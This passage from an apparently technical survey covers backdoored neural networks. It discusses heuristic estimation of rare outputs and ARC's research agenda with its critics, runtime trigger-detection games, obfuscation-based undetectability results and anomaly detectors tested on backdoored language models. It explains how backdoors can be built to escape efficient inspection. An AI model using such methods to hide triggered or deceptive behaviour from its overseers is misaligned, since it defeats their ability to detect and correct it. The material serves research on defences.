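Let $G$ be an efficient estimator that reads a network's weights and returns a number between 0 and 1. If it uses arguments that an efficient search can find in the weights, count that search as part of $G$. Now consider a test that flags each network with probability equal to $G$'s estimate. Its distinguishing advantage is the difference between the average estimates for backdoored and clean networks, so if the backdoor is white-box undetectable,

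$$\big|\mathbf{E}[G(\tilde h)] - \mathbf{E}[G(h)]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

for some negligible $\varepsilon$. Let $Q$ be the true quantity, with average $q_0$ over clean networks and $q_1$ over backdoored ones. The average errors on the two kinds of network must then satisfy

$$\big|\mathbf{E}[G(h) - Q(h)]\big| + \big|\mathbf{E}[G(\tilde h) - Q(\tilde h)]\big| \;\ge\; |q_1 - q_0| - \varepsilon.$$

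If the true averages differ by 0.4, the two errors add up to almost 0.4 or more, but if the averages are equal, the inequality places no limit on the errors.

Averages over ordinary inputs are almost equal for clean and backdoored networks, since measuring an average, such as the error rate, is an efficient test that would distinguish them if they differed. An estimator that is accurate on clean networks is also accurate on backdoored ones, to whatever precision sampling can check. Otherwise, an inspector could detect the backdoor by comparing the estimate with a measurement.

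A heuristic estimate can be correct without helping against a backdoor. Suppose a network contains a lock that overrides its decision when 256 bits of the input match a stored pattern. If the bits are random and independent, each matches with probability 1/2, so the lock opens by chance with probability $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$. A bank that processes a trillion applications should expect no accidental openings, but a customer who has the pattern can open the lock every time by setting the bits to match. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses a combination lock to make the related point that a guess of zero takes no computation and is already extremely accurate in absolute terms.

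Worst-case quantities can differ completely between clean and backdoored networks. Let $Q$ be the share of applications for which some change smaller than $\gamma$ alters the decision. If clean networks are robust at that distance and the backdoor works on every application, $Q$ is 0 for clean networks and 1 for backdoored ones. An estimator's errors on the two kinds of network then add up to at least $1 - \varepsilon$. As with proofs, this result requires robust clean networks and a white-box undetectable backdoor. So far, only the obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues offer both.

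For the colliding inputs of Bogdanov and colleagues, an estimator does better than a certifier. With 10,000 inputs and 100 rows, treating the rows as independent gives an estimate of about $10^{30}$ sign vectors that work as well as the planted key. For an honest matrix, the true number is typically within about 7% of this. The estimate therefore correctly indicates that such collisions exist, with or without a backdoor, while a sound certifier can only fail to rule them out.

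### A one per cent prior and a revealed key

Suppose the bank believes that 1% of suppliers plant a white-box undetectable backdoor and that the rest deliver robust networks. Let $Q$ be 1 for a backdoored network and 0 for a clean one. The average squared error of an estimator $G$ is

$$0.99\,\mathbf{E}\big[G(h)^2\big] + 0.01\,\mathbf{E}\big[(1 - G(\tilde h))^2\big].$$

Because $G$ is efficient, replacing $\tilde h$ with $h$ in the second term changes the total by at most $0.01\varepsilon$. For a network on which the estimate is $g$, the two terms then combine to

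$$0.99\,g^2 + 0.01\,(1-g)^2 = (g - 0.01)^2 + 0.0099.$$

This is smallest at $g = 0.01$. An estimator that returns 1% for every network is therefore as good as any efficient estimator, up to a negligible difference. It is also calibrated, since exactly 1% of the networks to which it assigns 1% have a backdoor. But the 1% comes entirely from what the bank believed about its suppliers. If the true share is 20%, an efficient inspector can't correct the mistake by examining the weights.

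A statistically undetectable backdoor may leave slightly more evidence. In the example with 10,000 inputs and 100 rows, a test that sums the squares of the first-layer weights flags about 51.4% of backdoored networks and 48.6% of clean ones. The bank's estimate of the probability that a network is backdoored rises to 1.06% if the test flags it and falls to 0.95% otherwise.

Now suppose a former Snoogle employee leaks the backdoor key. The bank uses it to turn a few dozen applications into triggers, and the decision flips each time. The key acts as an additional argument:

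$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(Q) = 0.01, \qquad \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(Q, \mathsf{bk}) = 1.$$

The earlier estimate was reasonable by the standard in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If every supplier had to reveal any key it held, the estimate would rise to 100% in 1% of cases and fall to 0% in the rest, which averages to the earlier 1%. In practice, Snoogle would not reveal its key, and an honest supplier, which has no key, may be unable to show that none exists.

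| Quantity | Clean network | Backdoored network | Best efficient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on ordinary applications | 5% | 5% | 5% for both |
| Chance that a random application opens the lock | 0 | $2^{-256}$ | practically 0 for both |
| Share of applications that a small change can flip | 0 | 1 | 0.01 for both |

A sound certifier would have to reject practically all of these networks, including the clean ones. An estimator does not have to reject them. The bank can multiply the estimator's 1% by the likely cost of fraud and set that money aside, although it cannot use the estimate to choose between two suppliers' networks.

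However, an estimate comes with no guarantee, and it matters who supplies the arguments. The bank can accept a proof from Snoogle without trusting Snoogle, because nothing Snoogle leaves out can make a valid proof wrong. But leaving out arguments can make a heuristic estimate misleading. In the example of the two correlations, a trainer who wanted the rate to look like 3% could reveal only the first. A trainer who wanted a low estimate could reveal only arguments that lower it.

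### Explaining a network while it trains

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), accepts that analysing the finished weights of an adversarially obfuscated network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's proposed answer is to watch the training, record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights, and give this record to the estimator. Developers could then estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and train the model to lower it.

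The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* states the goal more precisely. A training algorithm $T$ turns random bits $s$ into weights $T(s)$. An explaining algorithm $E$ receives the same random bits and produces an explanation $E(s)$ in about the same time. The estimator $G$ receives both, together with a randomly chosen question $c$ about the network. Let $\mu_s(c)$ be the true answer, an average of the network's output $M_s(c,x)$ over random inputs $x$. ARC conjectures that a suitable $E$ and $G$ always exist with

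$$\mathbf{E}_{c,s}\Big[\big(G(T(s), E(s), c, \varepsilon) - \mu_s(c)\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbf{E}_{c,s}\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_s(c,x)\big].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. The right-hand side is the error from running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs, and $G$ may take about as long as those runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $G$ has to match the accuracy of 10,000 samples. Because the question is random, the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

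ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", which it has not defined formally. Roughly, the estimator must derive its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 100 bits, the default estimate of its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all of a hundred tested inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only the inputs it has checked and returns $100/2^{100}$, or about $10^{-28}$, unless the explanation gives a reason for the pattern. The rule that produces this odd-looking estimate also prevents the estimator from being used to conclude that a network is safe because it behaved well in every test.

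The backdoor theorems do not contradict this conjecture. A dishonest training run involves choosing a key, so an explaining algorithm that receives every random bit can include the key in its explanation. The key is also short. For the random-feature backdoor in a colour image, it can consist of 512 non-zero numbers. ARC notes in its work on backdoors that a defender with the secret key could easily tell the backdoored network from the honestly trained one.

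This is a promising answer for a developer who trains a model and runs the explaining algorithm on the real training process, but it helps the bank much less. Snoogle could run the explaining algorithm on a false record in which the layered weights appear as ordinary Gaussian draws, and the random-feature backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who has all those numbers. ARC does not require the estimator to check explanations, partly because some true ones have no short proof. For example, a training algorithm might try many random candidates and keep an unusually unlucky one. Checking explanations could also multiply the running time by the number of parameters, which ARC does not expect to be practical.

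Even an honest developer still lacks the most important part, a way to find structure and turn it into useful advice. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC's first experiments tested the more modest task of estimating how often a model does something rare. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. As with the bank's held-out applications, random sampling would almost always miss behaviour that is rare enough.

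*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often small transformers output a particular next token (a word or piece of a word) on random inputs. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs came from eight distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

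Two of the methods searched for inputs that produce the token. They drew such inputs more often than they naturally occur and gave each one less weight to compensate. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, applied the presumption of independence. It split the model's final internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to register an event with probability $10^{-9}$.

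Both search methods beat the independence method, which beat a simple extrapolation from a bell curve. Wu and Hilton nevertheless preferred to develop the independence approach, because a search fails when triggers are too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the output bits as random gives that output a probability of $2^{-256}$. A search would fail on the signature backdoor for the same reason.

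The ranking also depends on how one scores the methods. With $p$ the true probability and $q$ the estimate, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Since several methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an auditor would not have those probabilities. They repeated the comparison on the same models with a penalty that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the independence method gave estimates that were too high, especially for those tokens.

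Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method that reaches a rare event in stages. If a tenth of the samples at each stage reach the next, nine stages correspond to a probability of $10^{-9}$. The method works on the model's internal activations, so it doesn't have to find an input that causes the event. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, it did better than the independence method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the independence method did better because it erred toward overestimates. The new method has to assume a distribution for the activations, and some of its worst underestimates came from a poor fit in the tails. The true values are uncertain too, since an event with probability $10^{-9}$ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

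### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC's strongest results so far concern networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output without running the network on any input. The method describes the values in each layer by their cumulants, which it calculates from the cumulants of the previous layer. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian distribution.

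A network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$ from two independent standard Gaussian inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each inner ReLU has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so their difference has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If the difference were Gaussian, the final output would average $\sqrt{0.682/2\pi} = 0.329$. The true average is 0.282. Correcting for the fourth cumulant, which measures how heavy the tails are, lowers the estimate to 0.313. In a wide network, each unit sums many inputs, which makes the Gaussian approximation much better before any correction.

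For networks of fixed depth and width $n$, Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs a factor of $n$ less computation than sampling to reach the same error, when the required error is small enough. The proof covers networks with polynomial activations, but the experiments used ReLUs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. Their advantage was larger for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, they sometimes estimated a probability to within 30% when it was a hundred times too small for sampling to detect with similar computation.

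The algorithms use fewer arithmetic operations than sampling, but they often took longer to run because the researchers had not optimised them for the hardware. They also perform worse on deeper networks. In 2026 ARC ran a public contest for better methods. The second phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units, and entries were due by 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

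The main limitation of these methods is that they rely on the weights being random. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that tracks only low-order ones would miss them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that an explanation built during training could identify the important ones, perhaps by describing a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC admits that this doesn't quite work as stated, since a network might begin by applying a one-way function to its own weights. In 2025 it reported partial progress on networks that have a very wide hidden layer and whose output weights are the only ones trained.

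### Objections to the programme

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He left because of doubts about the plan and explained them in three posts. ARC recommends the posts in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

One of Matolcsi's main worries in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is that some facts about a model have no explanation inside it. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an estimator has to take that pattern as given. But if the estimator can also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, it can miss the deception it is supposed to find. An ARC researcher replied in the comments in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to take only facts about the data as given, preferring simple ones. The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as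 the model itself, so it should not qualify. The researcher conceded that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious.

Correlations in the data can also make an estimate badly wrong. *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with probability $10^{-6}$. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives $10^{-18}$. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears twice in 10,000 prompts, assuming independence gives a probability of $8 \times 10^{-12}$. If the three always occur together, the true probability is 25 million times higher. This correlation comes from the prompts people write, so analyzing the weights may not reveal it. ARC answers that the estimator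 only has to know as much as the model does, but Matolcsi never found a clear meaning for this.

ARC also relies on a belief that every surprising mathematical fact has a reasonably short explanation. Matolcsi offers a possible counterexample, the Hadamard conjecture, a statement about grids of $+1$s and $-1$s that mathematicians expect to be true although ARC found no simple argument for it. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes random networks as a test case for the computational no-coincidence conjecture, a related open question. Backdoors raise a different problem, because the key explains a planted backdoor perfectly, but nobody can find the key efficiently from the weights.

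There is also a practical obstacle, because an explanation built up during training has to start when training starts, and companies often adapt a model they trained earlier. Matolcsi thinks ARC might have to ask them to train a new one from scratch. ARC also hopes to use explanations to notice when a model acts for unusual reasons. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi expects harmless but unfamiliar situations to cause false alarms and reports that no working algorithm exists. *A Mike's-Eye View* also reports that nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture.

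Matolcsi puts the full plan's chance of success at roughly zero and says that ARC's researchers usually put it at 10% to 20%. Another critic later spent about three months at ARC and, in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, partly withdrew their earlier objections.

The objection closest to the backdoor theorems concerns Christiano's example of a model that causes a catastrophe only when its input contains the factors of a large published number. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for deception with a distribution of inputs that gives every possible prompt some probability. But Matolcsi points out that any distribution people can write down today gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimator would therefore put the chance of catastrophe astronomically low, and training the model to reduce that estimate would probably not remove the behaviour. ARC acknowledges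 the problem and expects to need a more sophisticated kind of estimate, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

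## Detecting the trigger when it is used

Runtime detection means deciding whether a given input is a trigger, and the 2022 impossibility results do not cover it. If a backdoor is activated by the factors of a large number, anyone using it has to put those factors into the input, where a monitor can also read them. Similarly, the bank could examine each application as it arrives instead of trying to judge Snoogle's network as a whole.

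The undetectability results concern an inspector who has a network but no particular input. Making a trigger requires the backdoor key, so an input with a trigger may contain evidence of the backdoor that can't be found in the weights. In the obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues, for example, the seed and signature are in the trailing digits of the input. A bank that knows this layout can run each application twice, scrambling the trailing digits the second time. An ordinary application gets the same decision both times, but scrambling a trigger destroys its seed, so the decision reverts to what it would have been without the trigger.

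A bank that relies on such a check must run it on every application for as long as it uses the network, instead of certifying the network once. It discovers a backdoor only when somebody tries to use it.

### The game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines runtime detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. All functions in the game output 0 or 1 and belong to a fixed class $\mathcal{F}$, such as decision trees below a certain size.

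1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and an original function $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ in $\mathcal{F}$ with
$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[f^*(x)\ne f(x)]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*).$$
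4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender sees the function's complete description and can draw further random inputs. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

The defender cannot recognise the trigger by its appearance, because it comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs. In this respect the defender's task is harder than the bank's, since Snoogle's triggers contain signatures or other additions that ordinary applications lack. But it is also easier in another respect, because the attacker in the game cannot design the triggers as Snoogle can.

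### Why the trigger is random

An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which the functions differ. Either function could equally well be the original, so the defender would have no basis for deciding whether that input is a trigger.

Even if the trigger is random, letting the attacker see it before choosing $f$ gives the attacker too much power. Suppose each function in the class approves exactly one $n$-bit application and refuses all others. An attacker who already knows $x^*$ can choose the $f$ that approves only $x^*$, and an $f^*$ that approves only some other random application. The two functions disagree on just two inputs out of $2^n$. Whether the function is $f$ or $f^*$, the defender sees a function that approves one random application, together with a second, unrelated application, so no method can do better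 than random guessing. The attacker wins by removing an existing backdoor, because the original function $f$ is the one that treats $x^*$ specially.

Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to $f$ first. The random trigger is then almost certainly an application that $f$ refuses, and the only function in the class that approves it approves nothing else. The defender can raise the alarm whenever the function approves the input, which happens by chance with probability $2^{-n}$.

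### Learning the function again

How well the defender can do in general depends on how freely the functions in the class can vary. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, a rule that approves everyone whose income is at least $k$ can approve or refuse any one applicant, depending on $k$, but no such rule can approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer. The class of these rules therefore has VC dimension 1.

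For a class of VC dimension $d$ and a defender with unlimited time, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best possible confidence is

$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Defence succeeds almost every time when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$.

The defender predicts how the original function would have answered a given input. They label $m-1$ random inputs using the function they received, and predict the answer from these examples alone. They repeat this with fresh samples and take a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the received function's answer, they flag the input as a trigger.

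A prediction method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994 errs with probability at most $d/m$, where $m$ is the sample size. A larger sample therefore improves the predictions, but it is more likely to include an input on which $f^*$ differs from $f$. Choosing $m$ close to $1/(5\varepsilon)$ keeps that chance at or below 20%.

Let $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, so that each sample has about 200,000 inputs and each prediction errs with probability at most 0.5%. Each sample is contaminated independently, so among 2,000 votes, the chance that a quarter or more come from contaminated samples is at most $e^{-10}$, or 0.005%. Prediction errors may not be independent, because the same input may be hard to predict every time. But they affect at most 0.5% of votes on average, so they can affect half or more of the votes on at most 1% of inputs, and a quarter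 or more on at most 2%. The defender therefore errs on at most 1% of ordinary inputs and about 2% of triggers, and wins at least about 98.5% of games.

No method can do much better in general. The attacker can take 1,000 inputs that the class shatters, label them at random, and flip the label of the trigger. The result is still a random labelling, so the other 999 labels give no information about the one that changed. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, this attack limits any defender to about 99.95%. With $\varepsilon$ around $1/1{,}000$, the defender can only guess.

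A rarer backdoor is harder to find with held-out applications, but it leaves cleaner samples for relearning the function. ARC puts a neural network's VC dimension at roughly its number of parameters, so for a network with 7 billion parameters, 99% confidence in the guarantee would still require an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-13}$ and two trillion examples per sample. ARC adds that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, and that training in practice usually needs far fewer examples than they suggest.

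The guarantee also depends on the trigger being random, since the relearned function might be wrong on inputs that Snoogle chose to make it fail. Defence is sometimes possible even against such inputs. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) gives a defence for every task of bounded VC dimension in a model where the attacker chooses the inputs. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) describes one for threshold rules like the income cut-off, using selective classification, in which the defender may decline to answer. If two rules fit all the known examples but disagree on a new input, that input is suspect. With 1,000 trustworthy examples, the only suspect applicants are those with incomes between the highest refused and the lowest approved, on average about 0.2% of all applicants.

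### Sampling nearby functions

Christiano and colleagues give a second defence that does not relearn the function from scratch. The defender draws a single function $h$ at random from the class, favouring those close to the function $f'$ they received, and flags the input if $h$ and $f'$ disagree on it. The probability of drawing $h$ is proportional to

$$P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f'|}$$

where $P$ is a prior distribution over the class and $|h-f'|$ is the share of inputs on which the two functions disagree. Replacing $f$ with $f^*$ changes this probability by a factor of at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$. For $m=1/\varepsilon$ that is about 7.4, so the backdoor can make a misleading answer at most 7.4 times as likely. This holds even at the trigger, although the attacker designed $f^*$ around it.

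The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor than the one for voting. But Christiano and colleagues find this approach more promising for real backdoors, because it needs only one draw and the defender could approximate it by randomly changing the network's weights.

### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so an efficient defender needs a faster learner, which exists for some classes. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if an efficient algorithm can learn any function in it from random examples, under any distribution, to any desired accuracy with high probability. Using such a learner in the voting method gives an efficient defence if $\varepsilon$ is below one over some polynomial. For 99% confidence, about 920 votes are enough if each prediction has at most a 1 in 600 chance of being wrong.

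This argument requires only the original function to be learnable, because a typical sample contains no input on which the backdoored function differs from it. So if honest training can find a loan program from examples, the bank may be able to train a similar one on the answers of Snoogle's network. The copy would not be exact, though. If the majority vote disagreed with Snoogle's network on 3% of ordinary applications, the bank would flag 3% of its honest customers.

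Defence can also be possible when efficient learning is not. One example is a class of $2^n$ functions that each assign random answers to all inputs. Any two of them disagree on about half the inputs, so the attacker has no $f^*$ close enough to $f$, and the defender wins by accepting everything. But an efficient algorithm cannot learn the class, because the rules it can output are too few for any of them to approximate a typical random function.

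The defender wins in this example only because the attacker has no legal move, so Christiano and colleagues also give a version in which each function may have one exception, listed in its description. The attacker can then plant a backdoor, and the defender can check the description to see whether the input is the exception. Both versions assume an idealised setting in which every program can consult an enormous shared table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the table if one-way functions exist. The difficulty is that two keys of a pseudorandom function might produce nearly identical functions.

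### Circuits that no efficient defender can protect

If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. The proof uses a pseudorandom function $C_K$ whose key $K$ can be "punctured" at an input $x^*$. The punctured key $K\{x^*\}$ computes the function on every other input, but to anyone who has only this key, the value $C_K(x^*)$ looks like a random bit.

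The attacker's original function is the obfuscated circuit $f=iO(C_K)$. Once the attacker knows the trigger, they obfuscate a circuit that uses the punctured key and has the wrong answer for $x^*$ written into it:

$$f^* = iO\left(x\mapsto\begin{cases}C_{K\{x^*\}}(x) & \text{if } x\ne x^*\\ 1-C_K(x^*) & \text{if } x=x^*\end{cases}\right)$$

Let $\tilde f$ be the same construction with the right answer written in. Then, even for a defender who is looking at $x^*$,

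$$f\;\approx\;\tilde f\;\approx\;f^*.$$

The first relation holds because $f$ and $\tilde f$ give the same output on every input, so the obfuscator hides the difference. The second holds because the two circuits differ in only one stored bit, and nobody who has only the punctured key can tell the right bit from the wrong one. An efficient defender therefore wins with probability at most negligibly above one half.

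A defender with unlimited time would win almost every game, because $f^*$ differs from $f$ on only one of the $2^n$ inputs. For $n=256$, $\varepsilon$ is about $10^{-77}$, far below one over the VC dimension of any circuit that fits in a computer.

The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for every circuit. This is less worrying for the bank because the original function in the proof gives random-looking answers, which nobody would want from a loan program. If the attacker started from an efficiently learnable function instead, the voting defence would defeat the attack.

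### Counting questions in a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, with earlier results determining the next test, until it reaches a leaf that gives the decision. Christiano and colleagues found a defence for polynomial-size trees that takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. The defence counts the distinct tests on the path to the leaf and flags the input if there are too many.

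The defence assumes that inputs are uniformly random bit strings, so a leaf reached after $k$ distinct questions receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender flags every input that takes 17 or more questions. Each leaf at that depth or deeper receives fewer than one in 100,000 inputs, so the defender flags fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

To see why this catches triggers, let $k$ and $k^*$ be the number of questions that $f$ and $f^*$ ask about $x^*$. Some inputs give the same answers as $x^*$ to all of these questions. They make up at least a fraction $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs, and $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on every one of them. Hence

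$$2^{-(k+k^*)}\le\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below $10^{-10}$, then $k+k^*$ is at least 34. Because the trigger is random and the attacker chose $f$ before seeing it, $k$ is at most 16 with probability over 99%. In that case, the backdoored tree needs at least 18 questions to single out the few inputs that the backdoor affects, which is over the limit.

The defence runs the tree on no other input and needs no examples. A learning-based defence also exists, because trees can be learned efficiently from queries and the defender can query the tree freely, but it evaluates the tree many times. However, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows that for general distributions, querying a suspect function speeds up learning by at most a constant factor, which is one reason to look for defences that suit particular distributions.

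Real loan applications are not uniformly random. If nearly everyone with a high income also owns a home and has savings, asking about savings after income and home ownership rules out few people, so even a long path can be common. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar methods would work for other functions that are constant over large regions, perhaps even when inputs are not uniform.

### Defences that read the mechanism

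Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way the function computes its answer on the given input. Their main example counts the tests a decision tree applies to the input. They are interested in such defences because of the analogy with deceptive alignment, where training a new model might reproduce the fault.

An obvious mechanistic defence for logical formulas would be to look at the inputs reaching each "and" or "or" gate and flag combinations that rarely occur. Thomas Read found a backdoor that this misses. Write "and" as multiplication and "or" as $\vee$, and compare

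$$f = x_4x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f^* = \big((x_1\vee x_4x_2)\,x_2\vee x_4x_3\big)\,x_3.$$

They disagree only on the input $(1,1,1,0)$. The same pattern works for any number $n$ of variables, always with one exceptional input out of $2^n$. But on random inputs, every gate receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so nothing looks unusual when the trigger arrives. The backdoor becomes visible when someone multiplies out the formula:

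$$f^* = x_1x_2x_3\vee x_4x_3.$$

With $n$ variables, the first term becomes a product of $n-1$ of them, which the trigger satisfies but a random input almost never does. A mechanistic defence may therefore have to rewrite a function before examining it, and for some functions, finding a form that reveals the trigger could be the hard part.

It is unclear what counts as one mechanism in a neural network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that current methods for decomposing a network identify which internal features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms are active, since mechanisms lie in the weights. Christiano, who returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that nobody can yet tell from a failing model's activations that something has gone wrong. In 2026, an ARC researcher described the center's work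 on detecting unusual mechanisms as "mostly on the back burner" while it concentrates on explaining why models perform well.

Christiano and colleagues say a central challenge is to find a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They suggest polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, no efficient algorithm can learn this class under an assumption related to factoring. Christiano and colleagues' 2024 paper leaves open whether an efficient defender can protect it.

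ARC also proposes variants of the game. The attacker might have limited computing power or have to learn the original function from data. The attacker might also choose the trigger, provided it passes a test that takes a lot of computation. Or the defender might see a record of the attacker's computation, analogous to watching a model being trained.

### Runtime detectors for trained networks

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes the practical method closest to sampling nearby functions. Its detector makes many small random changes to a network's weights and records how each change affects the loss on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. For the new input, it measures the loss against the network's original answer. If the loss on the new input rises and falls with the loss on the trusted inputs, the network probably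 handles them the same way. A low correlation suggests that a different mechanism produced the answer.

On image classifiers whose training data contained 5% poisoned examples, the detector scored 0.93 on average, against 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that stops a fully effective attack without reducing accuracy scores 1. With 0.1% poisoned examples, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59 respectively. The researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the best score, which a bank that had never seen a trigger could not do.

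The results were stronger for language models with about 2 and 8 billion parameters. Given a random trigger and a random ordinary input, the detector rated the trigger as more suspicious at least 98% of the time. On a model that misbehaved only when a user's biography implied that they were a software engineer, the detector scored 98%, while the best method based on internal activations scored 76%. The detector also separated triggers from ordinary inputs perfectly in a model trained to make the activations of the two look alike.

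Keenan and colleagues explain these results by arguing that a backdoor must rely on weight changes that hardly affect ordinary answers, since otherwise it would reduce accuracy. They acknowledge that this separation between the backdoor and ordinary answers is never exact, and it fails almost completely for the output weights in the random-feature backdoor. There, a trigger reverses every feature and the network's answer, so any change to the output weights affects the loss on the triggered application almost exactly as it affects the loss on the original. A detector that varied only those weights would find nothing unusual. Varying the first layer as well might expose the trigger, because small changes there destroy the backdoor.

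The detector needs many runs of the network and a set of inputs that the bank trusts the network to process normally. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that needs less computation, then theirs for confirmation. Earlier, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compared many detectors on models trained to answer differently in different contexts. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

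Even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones when triggers are rare. In the game, half of all inputs are triggers, but suppose the bank receives a million applications, ten of which are triggers, and its detector flags 1% of the ordinary ones. It then flags about 10,000 ordinary applications and at most ten triggers, so at most about one in a thousand flagged applications is a trigger.

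False alarms also accumulate in systems that act in many steps. *IDEA* (2026), a detector for AI agents that operate computer screens, is designed to flag at most 1% of clean steps. At a 1% rate, if errors were independent, a clean task of 100 steps would set off at least one alarm 63% of the time. *TMT* (2026), a detector for robots, instead limits the share of clean runs that contain any alarm, and is calibrated using only runs without triggers.

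## Repairing the network or checking how it was trained

The bank could alter the network so that a backdoor no longer works, or control the training so that Snoogle cannot plant one. Neither approach requires knowing whether a backdoor exists, so undetectability is not an obstacle in itself.

### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing replaces the network's score at an input with its average score over noisy copies of that input:

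$$\bar h(x) = \mathbf{E}_t\big[h(x+t)\big]$$

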